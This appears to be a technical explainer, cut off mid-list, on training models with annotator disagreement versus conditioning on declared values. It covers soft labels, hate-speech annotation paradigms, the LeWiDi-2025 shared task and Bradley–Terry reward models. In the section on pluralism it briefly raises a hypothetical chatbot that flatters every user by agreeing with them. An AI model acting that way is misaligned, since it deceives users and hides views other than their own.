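# Training on annotator disagreement or conditioning on a declared value

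## Why labels are contested, and two ways to use them

Annotators are people who label or rate the items that developers use to train or test a machine learning model. They may mark a social media post as hateful, judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, or pick the better of two replies to the same question. People often disagree on these tasks, partly because they hold different values. Developers can handle this disagreement in two ways. They can train a model on the whole spread of labels, often with demographic metadata (recorded facts about the annotators, such as age, gender or country), so that it predicts how opinion divides. Or they can give the model a declared value, meaning a value, principle or policy stated in words, and have it judge by that.

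Dataset makers usually collect several labels for each item, keep the one most annotators chose (the majority label), and discard the others. An alternative is to keep the label distribution, or soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each label. If seven people out of ten mark a comment as safe and three mark it as harmful, the majority label is "safe" and the label distribution is 0.7 safe and 0.3 harmful. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten members of annotation teams. Three of them believed that their items had no single right label but needed one anyway for the work that came next.

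Reward models and safety models depend heavily on these labels. A reward model scores another model's responses, and developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its outputs. The model being scored is usually a language model (a system that generates text). A safety model judges whether a prompt or a response is harmful or breaks a policy. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public datasets for training reward models either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into a consensus.

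That merging hides a good deal of disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, and they disagreed about the better one in about 39% of pairs, leaving aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, the figure was 24%. Annotators also disagree about safety labels, at least in borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for annotators' agreement on prompts that a strong safety model had misclassified. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

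### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error, as when an annotator misreads the instructions, clicks the wrong button or gets tired. Sometimes the item is unclear. If a message is cut out of a longer thread, annotators may be unable to tell who "them" is or whether the writer is joking. Vague instructions can split annotators even when the item is clear. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a reply that declines to answer a question but shows the user how to search for the answer. A rule against unsafe replies does not settle whether that reply is unsafe. Annotators who understand the item and the instructions equally well can still differ in their values, for instance over whether frank information about sex is unsafe.

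Researchers name these causes differently. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for the instructions and call an undecidable item "impossible", while others use "ambiguity" for the wording of the item. The distinctions matter because retraining annotators helps with error but not with an unclear text. Harvey's team cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although the task was the more likely cause.

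The mix of causes depends on the task. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist assigned a cause to each of 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had disagreed about whether the text was offensive. The linguist attributed 1,699 (66%) to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguous wording, 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness. Swearing was a frequent source of disagreement. Some people find a word like "bitch" hurtful wherever it appears, while others barely notice it in a complaint about a second wave of Covid. The 66% figure probably overstates the role of subjectivity somewhat. The original dataset had strict quality control, which kept careless workers out, and the linguist knew little about the annotators and inferred personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic. About 40% of the tweets also had more than one plausible cause, and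 the count uses only the first.

In preference data, by contrast, many disputes have little to do with values. Among the disputed pairs that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand, response length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators noticed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Disagreement over refusing on safety grounds appeared in 16% of the MultiPref cases and none of the HelpSteer2 cases. So much of the disagreement here is about taste, which counts as a "value" only in a loose sense. Further still from disputes over values are tasks such as marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) attributes 67.2% of disagreements in a Bavarian sample to annotator error, against 10.5% in an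 English one, with guideline revisions as another large cause.

It is hard to tell which of these causes explains the disagreement over a single item. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a person with a settled view should give the same label twice. An item probably touches on values if annotators contradict one another but not themselves, and is probably unclear or difficult if they contradict themselves as well. The team took 50 disputed items from each of four datasets and had 16 annotators label them twice, two weeks apart. The annotators repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time, while two different annotators matched 66.7% of the time. Two researchers then sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories were not significantly related to the agreement figures, and the two researchers' agreement with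 each other ranged from a kappa of 0.47 on one task to 0.02 on another. The experiment was small, but it is a reason not to assume that every split vote reflects a clash of values.

Asking annotators for reasons is a more direct method. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, then judged in a second round which labels and explanations were valid. This is slow, and larger projects tend to use cruder filters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from 123 people, then removed 19 of the raters for low-quality work. The warning signs included suspiciously fast answers and giving every conversation the same label, although the second sign would also flag a rater who sincerely found all 350 conversations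 safe.

Still, not all of the variation is noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a case study in which certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged, a pattern that random slips would not produce. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences of this sort, because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. Model builders can use the distinction that Xu and Jurgens (2026) draw in *Beyond Consensus* between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which only blurs the label distribution.

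### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Whether a difference in values counts as a defect depends on what the dataset is for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates two purposes. Descriptive annotation invites annotators to give their own judgement, and the result works like a detailed survey of beliefs. Prescriptive annotation asks them to set their own views aside and apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive annotation.

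In a prescriptive project, a split vote is a fault, and someone has to correct the annotators or rewrite the guidelines. In a descriptive project, it may be what the researcher wants to study, or it may be error, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a remedy for subjectivity. That remedy is prescriptive, and in a survey of beliefs it would destroy the data. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers have never chosen between the two approaches, and have ended up with labels that neither record a readable range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

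Their experiment shows how much the choice matters. They recruited 60 annotators in the UK through a crowdsourcing site and assigned them at random to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The posts came from an older corpus in which three annotators had split two to one on each of them, with 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful by majority vote. Only the instructions differed:

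| Group | Question put to annotators | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition only | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of the statistic for more than two annotators. Agreement in the descriptive group was 73.90%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have given about 67%. The prescriptive group agreed significantly more (p < 0.001).

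The control group had a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group. Its members agreed no better than people who had simply given their opinion, and they tended to split over the same posts. It seems that annotators given only a short statement of principle fell back on their own views, and that the detail in the longer guidelines raised agreement. The size of the gap is partly due to the choice of posts, since the team deliberately picked ones that had already divided annotators. High agreement also doesn't prove that the guidelines describe hate speech well, because people can apply a bad rule consistently. Even long guidelines have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement, and somebody has to decide whose belief the guidelines will contain.

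### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want AI systems to serve people with different values call the goal pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three versions of it:

- Overton pluralism: the system presents the full range of reasonable answers together (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time).
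- Steerable pluralism: someone can direct the system to follow a particular view or value, and its answers then faithfully reflect it.
- Distributional pluralism: the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

Each version requires people to decide which answers are reasonable, which values a user may steer towards, or which population the system should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats whose judgements define success as a separate question from which of the three to choose. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that all three describe a system's outputs in aggregate. A chatbot that flatters every user by agreeing with them could match the population's spread of opinion quite well without ever showing anyone a view other than their own. This objection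 applies mainly to conversation and is weaker for a model that scores or classifies.

### The two approaches as formulas

Let x be an item, y a label and v a declared value. The first approach estimates P(y|x), the probability that a random annotator from some population gives x the label y. A related aim for reward models is pairwise calibration, where the share of reward functions that score one response above another equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The second approach estimates P(y|x,v), the probability of label y given the item and the value.

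The value v can come from three places. A person may state it, for example in a survey. A language model may infer it from the person's past ratings and summarize it in a short text called a value profile. Or the operator of a service may write it as a policy, which no annotator has to agree with.

When v ranges over values that annotators actually hold, and each annotator falls under exactly one of them, a standard rule of probability links the two approaches:

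P(y|x) = Σᵥ P(v|x) · P(y|x,v)

The overall label distribution is an average of the distributions for each value, weighted by the share of the item's annotators who judge by that value. An operator's policy has no weight in this average unless some annotators happen to judge by it.

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke that contains crude language, and annotators decide whether to flag it as offensive. 70% of the annotators tolerate crude language and each flag the joke with probability 0.1. The other 30% are sensitive to it and each flag the joke with probability 0.9. The overall flag rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, so the majority label is "safe". A perfect model trained on annotator disagreement would output 0.34. A perfect model conditioned on a declared value would output 0.1 if the value is tolerance of crude language and 0.9 if it is sensitivity to it.

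The calculation cannot be reversed, because a population in which every person flags the joke with probability 0.34 would produce the same label distribution as the divided one. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to model individuals: a model of the whole population does not represent who disagrees, or why. In the example, v accounts for about 60% of the variance in the labels. The rest is variation among people who share a value, and could come from error, an unclear joke or some other value that v leaves out.

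The weight P(v|x) depends on who rates each item. If the same population rates every item, the weight is P(v), here 0.7 and 0.3 for every joke. Aroyo and colleagues met this condition for their 350 conversations by showing all of them to every rater. In a companion set of 990 conversations, each rater saw only some, so the mix of values could differ between conversations. If half the people who rated the joke happened to be sensitive, the flag rate would rise to 0.5 even though nobody had changed their mind.

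Small panels add a further problem, since most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item. If five people were drawn at random from the invented population, a majority would vote to flag the item about 22% of the time, so even the "safe" label depends partly on who is drawn.

Real annotators are also less clearly divided than those in the example. There, a person who judged the joke twice, independently each time, would give the same answer 82% of the time, while two people drawn at random would agree 55% of the time. For the offensive-language items that Abercrombie and colleagues tested, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%.

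## Training a model on the full distribution of labels

To train a model on annotator disagreement, developers collect several labels for each item and store each label separately with the annotator's ID and often some demographic metadata. They then train a model on these records to output a probability for every possible label. In the earlier example, where seven of ten annotators marked a comment as safe, a good model would output about 0.7 for "safe" and 0.3 for "harmful".

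### The loss for a soft label

A loss function measures how far a model's output is from the target, and training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The usual choice is cross-entropy. If qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives to k, the loss for one item is

L = −Σₖ qₖ ln pₖ

If the model outputs 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "harmful" on the comment above, the loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.074 + 0.691 = 0.765. The table lists the loss for this output and others, along with the loss each would have if the developer kept only the majority label, "safe".

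| Model's output (safe, harmful) | Loss with the label distribution | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

If three in ten annotators find a comment harmful, a model trained on the label distribution has the lowest loss when it gives "harmful" a probability of 30%. If the model is trained on the majority label instead, its loss keeps falling as it approaches certainty that the comment is not harmful.

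The lowest possible loss here is 0.611, the entropy of the label distribution, which measures how divided the annotators are. Some developers instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which subtracts this entropy so that a perfect output scores 0. The model learns the same thing either way, because the entropy does not depend on the model's output.

Developers can train on the separate labels instead of calculating the shares. If they give the model a comment ten times, seven times with the label "safe" and three times with "harmful", the average loss over the ten copies exactly equals the soft-label loss. For a model that receives only the text, the only difference is that items with more labels count for more. Separate labels become useful when the model also receives information about who gave each one.

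### Three designs

The simplest design trains a model to predict the distribution of labels directly from the text. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that developers often adapt for classification. Direct prediction takes little compute, but it does not show which annotators disagree.

Another design predicts each annotator's label and then combines the predictions. Suppose a model gives five annotators probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 of marking a post as harmful. The average is 0.36. If the developer first converts each probability to the more likely label, only one of the five annotators is predicted to mark the post as harmful, and the average drops to 0.2. Averaging the probabilities keeps more information, but it works well only if the probabilities are accurate. Sorensen and Choi (2025) tried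 several methods on development data in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. For two datasets they averaged the probabilities, and for two others they took the midpoint between that average and the average of the single-label predictions.

This design is slower because the model has to run once for every annotator of every item. Sorensen and Choi's system took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to predict the 18,693 test labels in their largest dataset.

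One model can predict both the label distribution and an individual annotator's label. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, built a shared network with two output layers, or "heads". A soft head predicts the label distribution and trains mainly on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A hard head predicts one annotator's label and trains on cross-entropy. Training minimizes the two losses together, so the shared network has to support both predictions. Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025*, adapted DisCo, a model that also learns distributions for items and for annotators at the same time.

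### How a model receives information about annotators

Any model that predicts individual labels needs some representation of the individual. The most basic is an ID token, a new symbol that the developer adds to the model's vocabulary for each annotator and attaches to the text. The model learns a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. The symbol carries no information at first, so the model has to learn the embedding entirely from that person's labels, which is a problem when the person has labelled only a few items. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2024) describes a method called Annotator Aware Representations for Texts, which learns an embedding for each annotator partly in response to this weakness in earlier models that predicted each person's labels.

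A developer can also build an annotator's representation from known facts. Sarumi and colleagues tried a "passport" token based on an annotator's demographic metadata, and a "composite" token that averages the embeddings of the items the annotator gave a certain label. Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, turned the metadata into a list of numbers, passed it through a small extra layer and joined the result to the embedding of the text. When an annotator's age or gender was missing, they filled in the most common value, which gives some annotators the wrong profile.

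Other models represent groups of annotators instead of individuals. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, designed one for toxic comments. Its prediction depends on the annotator's demographic group a and on the group t that the comment is about, since people may judge an insult differently when it targets their own group. The model combines three embeddings:

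z = h(x) + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

h(x) represents the comment, eₐ the annotator's group and eₜ the target group. Wₐ and Wₜ are learned matrices that map the group embeddings into the same space as the comment. The model then passes z through one output layer for group a and another for group t, adds their scores and converts the sum into probabilities. During training, each label changes only the shared text encoder and the parts that belong to its two groups.

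A separate output layer for every pairing of groups would be simpler to describe but would need far more data. Ten annotator groups and eight target groups would require 80 output layers, compared with 18 in the additive design, and some pairings make up only about 1% of the data. Gupta and colleagues point out that their model needs only group membership, which is less intrusive than a detailed record of each person. But the model makes identical predictions for two annotators from the same group on the same comment, even if their past labels differ.

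Developers can give a large language model information about an annotator more directly, by putting it in the prompt as text. Sorensen and Choi begin each prompt with a description of the task and a line of the annotator's demographics, such as a 26-year-old Chinese man who is a master's student. They then add as many of that person's past ratings as fit within 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and end with the item to be rated. The model infers the annotator's habits from these examples, an ability called in-context learning. It can therefore predict a new annotator's ratings from a few examples, without retraining.

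Ignatev and colleagues included ten of an annotator's past ratings in each prompt. They compared choosing items similar to the new one with sampling items so that the annotator's labels appeared in their usual proportions. The proportional sample tended to give better distributions on rating scales, perhaps because it shows the model which parts of the scale a person uses. One annotator often gave a score of 0 where others gave negative scores, and the models reproduced this habit.

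### The LeWiDi-2025 shared task

A shared task is a competition in which research teams build systems for the same data. Learning With Disagreements, or LeWiDi, is a series of them about annotator disagreement. Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the third edition, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, organized around four datasets:

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Possible labels | Items | Annotators in total |
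|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC) | How sarcastic a response is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| MultiPICo (MP) | Whether a reply on Twitter or Reddit is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase (Par) | Whether two questions mean the same | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI (VEN) | Whether one sentence follows from another | One or more of entailment, neutral, contradiction | 500 | 4 |

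Some disagreements are wide. The four paraphrase annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4 when asked how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" The competition uses only the first round of VariErr NLI, so its targets include any labels the annotators rejected as mistakes in the second round.

Teams could enter two tasks. In the soft-label task, a system predicts the distribution of labels for each item. In the "perspectivist" task, it predicts the label that a particular annotator gave. For yes-or-no labels, the perspectivist score is the share of wrong predictions. For rating scales, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale.

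### Why the organizers replaced cross-entropy

Earlier editions scored soft labels with cross-entropy. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. Some of this behavior follows from the formula. If all annotators call a comment safe and a model gives "safe" a probability of only 0.6, the loss is 0.511, which is lower than the 0.611 for a perfect prediction on a comment that split annotators seven to three. This makes scores hard to interpret but doesn't change the ranking, because every system's score on a given test set includes the same entropy from the annotators' labels. More seriously, the loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose, so a single item could decide a system's rank.

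For MP and VEN, the organizers chose the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the annotators'. If the annotators split 0.7 and 0.3 and the model outputs 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). VEN annotators can choose several labels, so the VEN score is an average over the three possible labels.

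On a rating scale it also matters how far off the prediction is, and the Manhattan distance ignores this. For CSC and Par, the organizers therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. One item in CSC describes a man called Steve saying "hi!" to someone who walks into the room, and the response is "hi". Four annotators rated its sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2. Here is how two invented predictions would score:

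| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Prediction A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Prediction B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both predictions misplace a quarter of the probability, so their Manhattan distances are equal. Prediction A misplaces it by one step and prediction B by three, which makes B's Wasserstein distance three times as large. Cross-entropy is infinite for both, since neither gives any probability to a rating of 3.

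Ignatev and colleagues give a quick way to calculate the Wasserstein distance for ordered labels, which is to take running totals of each distribution from left to right and add up the absolute differences between them. For prediction B, the annotators' totals are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the prediction's are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1. They differ by 0.25 in three places, so the distance is 0.75. The largest possible distance depends on the length of the scale, so a score on CSC isn't comparable with one on Par.

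### Results

Sorensen and Choi's system, Opt-ICL, came first in both tasks. Ignatev and colleagues' DeMeVa came second and Nguyen and Dang's twinhter third. The organizers provided two baselines, one that answers at random and one that gives the most common answer in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout.

| System | CSC | MP | Par | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft-label task* | | | | |
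| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most common answer | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random answer | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |
| *Perspectivist task* | | | | |
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
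| Most common answer | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random answer | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

The leading systems beat the baselines comfortably on paraphrases but only slightly on irony. Opt-ICL's prediction of the share of people who find a reply ironic is off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for giving every item the same answer. This error is half the Manhattan distance, since there are two possible labels. Part of this error is unavoidable with only about five annotators per item. Opt-ICL was the only system that predicted individual irony labels significantly better than a baseline that predicts the most common answer.

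Twinhter's two wins, on Par and VEN, warrant some caution. Annotators in these datasets wrote a short explanation for each label, and Nguyen and Dang append that explanation to their model's input text. They don't describe a different format for test items. An explanation like "The companies are different" almost reveals the label, and a service predicting someone's judgement in advance would not have it.

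According to Leonardelli and colleagues, all three leading systems built their distributions from predictions for individual annotators. The organizers take this as a sign that understanding annotators improves predictions of the whole distribution. The result is suggestive, but the competition's format also favours the method. Each test item comes with the IDs of the people who labelled it, so a system can average its predictions for those people, whereas a model that receives only the text has to predict the votes of five unknown people. This advantage would disappear if the aim were to predict the views of a whole population.

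Direct prediction also did well on some datasets. PromotionGo, a system with no explicit information about annotators, tied for first on MP with a distance of 0.428. Its builders trained it on the same measure the competition used for scoring. Ignatev and colleagues trained RoBERTa directly on the distributions and got a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 on CSC, almost the same as the 0.792 from their competition entry, which used the much larger GPT-4o. On Par, which has only 400 training items, the direct method was clearly worse (1.558 against 1.120). Even twinhter is a partial exception to the pattern, because its 0.835 on CSC equals the score Nguyen and Dang report for their model without annotator information, while the version with that information scored 0.86.

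The jointly trained models ranked near the bottom. Sarumi and colleagues' entry did worse than predicting the most common answer on three of the four datasets, and the versions they improved after the competition roughly matched that baseline. However, they trained their network on fixed embeddings from small language models, while Opt-ICL adapted a model with 12 billion parameters. We therefore can't separate the effect of the design from that of the underlying language model.

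### Past ratings and demographics

Several teams ran ablations, removing parts of their systems to see which mattered. For Opt-ICL, past ratings mattered most. When Sorensen and Choi cut the examples in each prompt to one, the system got significantly worse in seven of eight comparisons, and the Wasserstein distance on Par rose from 1.20 to 2.27. Without training on the competition's data, the distance on CSC rose from 0.746 to 0.963. Removing the demographics raised the error rate on MP from 0.289 to 0.295 and made no significant difference on the other datasets.

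A likely reason is that past ratings already contain most of what demographics could add. If older annotators tend to find fewer replies ironic, an older person's ratings will usually show this, and will also show if that person is an exception. CSC also records only age and gender, so there is little demographic information to learn from. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, likewise found that language models learn little meaningful connection between demographics and labels.

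Teams that trained smaller models benefited more from metadata. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the McMaster team improved its version of RoBERTa with demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. In Nguyen and Dang's experiments, annotator information lowered the Manhattan distance on MP from 0.48 to 0.45 and the Wasserstein distance on Par from 2.04 to 0.98. But Par has only four annotators, so a line giving someone's age, gender, nationality and education probably just identifies the annotator, and the model learns little from it about how other people of that age or nationality would answer. The comparison on Par also mixes the effect of metadata with that of explanations, because the version without annotator information received everyone's explanations at once.

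Sarumi and colleagues' results show that such findings can be unstable. The combination of passport and composite tokens had the lowest error rate of their five methods on the MP development data, at 0.318, but the highest on the official test data, at 0.353. They conclude that the best method depends on the dataset and the metric.

### From irony to hate speech

Every annotator in the LeWiDi-2025 test sets also appears in the training data, so the competition measures how well a system predicts people whose ratings it already has. A real service would often have to make predictions for people who haven't rated anything. None of the four tasks concerns safety. The 2023 edition included misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, but the 2025 edition covers sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, where people may disagree about what a sentence means without holding different values.

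Judging hate speech is closer to what safety models do, and the evidence on demographics is mixed there too. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) added demographics to a range of models for two datasets, MHS (about 50,000 comments and 11,000 annotators) and POPQUORN (1,500 comments and 262 annotators). They measured AUC, the chance (out of 100) that a model ranks a random hateful or offensive example above a random harmless one. On POPQUORN, adding demographics to the prompts of three language models that had not been trained on the data lowered AUC by between 2.2 and 8.1 points. When they trained two small language models on the data with demographics in the prompt, AUC rose by 2.4 and 7.5 points. On MHS, where they kept the test annotators out of the training data, no trained model gained more than 0.6 points.

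Cai and Zafarani's own design uses demographics only where the text leaves room for doubt. It starts from a model that reads the text alone, calculates a demographic correction r, and adds the two:

z = z_text + αr

The z's are the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the uncertainty of the text-only prediction, measured by its entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29, so demographics would change it little. A prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97, so demographics could change it much more. With the language model BERTweet, this method raised AUC on POPQUORN from 71.6 to 75.7, compared with 73.9 for the same model with demographics simply added. On MHS, the gain over text alone was only 0.3 points.

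## Reward models that represent disagreement

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a language model on the reward model's scores. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

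P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose annotators pick A over B 60% of the time. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the gap equals 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The gap is the same whether the annotators are all nearly indifferent, each picking A six times out of ten, or form two camps with strong feelings, 60% who would always pick A and 40% who would always pick B.

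A Bradley–Terry model can therefore express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, observed this shrinkage when they trained on vote shares instead of majority labels. But a small gap does little to preserve the minority's choice once developers train a language model on the scores. In the usual form of RLHF, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales, where r is the response's score and β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, which gives a gap of 0.405. If A and B are equally likely at first and β is 0.1, training makes A about 58 times as likely as B, so the language model favors A about 98% of the time when choosing between the two.

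The votes also leave out how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20% each gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2. But 80% of the votes go against the information, so its score ends up 1.39 lower than the alternative's.

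Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training on such mixed data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. This can favour a response that no group cares much about. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average scores, yet medium ones beat each of them by 50.3% to 49.7% in pairwise votes. The ranking can also depend on which responses the dataset includes. In another example from the same paper, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to strong preferences is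 also risky, because it can give more influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Split votes in real preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry models assign smaller reward gaps between the two responses in pairs that divide annotators. For both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new examples. They measured AUC, the chance that a pair on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses has a smaller gap than a pair on which they agreed. The four models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so their gaps did not help identify the divisive pairs.

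Training on every label made the models less decisive. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability for the model's favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the reward gaps on divisive pairs apparently shrank no more than those on other pairs. Training on every label should have helped there, because the ideal gap for an evenly split pair is zero.

The causes of the disagreements may explain this. Zhang and colleagues sort them into ten categories under four headings: underspecified prompts, response style, refusals and errors. Besides length, style includes format, such as lists and headings (a factor in 20% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 32% of disputed HelpSteer2 pairs), aesthetic taste (14% and 22%) and the level of technical detail (10% in both). Annotators also disagree about how to refuse, and in 20% of the disputed MultiPref pairs they were comparing two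 different refusals. A reward model can easily learn that most annotators like long, well-formatted answers. It may then score such an answer highly even when annotators disagreed about its length or format.

Language models used as judges have a similar problem. In the same study, a judge with a widely used prompt named a winner in 76.0% of strongly divisive MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%.

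### Ensembles that match the vote

One remedy is to replace the single reward function with an ensemble. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each function in the ensemble a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For any two responses A and B, let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and p̂ the total weight of the functions that score A higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses is at most ε. Measuring this requires the vote shares but no annotator IDs or demographic metadata.

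On a pair that annotators split 60/40 in favor of A, a single deterministic reward that scores A higher gives p̂ = 1, so its squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. Five equally weighted rewards, three of which score A higher, give p̂ = 0.6 and a squared error of 0.

A single Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.405 would also have no error if we read its output as a probability. Halpern and colleagues, however, count only which response has the higher score, because a language model trained hard on one reward function will nearly always produce that response. The benefit of an ensemble comes from training a separate language model on each reward function. Three of the five language models would then favour A and two would favour B, and developers could show the models' answers together, match a model to each user or pick one at random.

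The team builds an ensemble in stages:

1. Train a first reward model on the vote shares.
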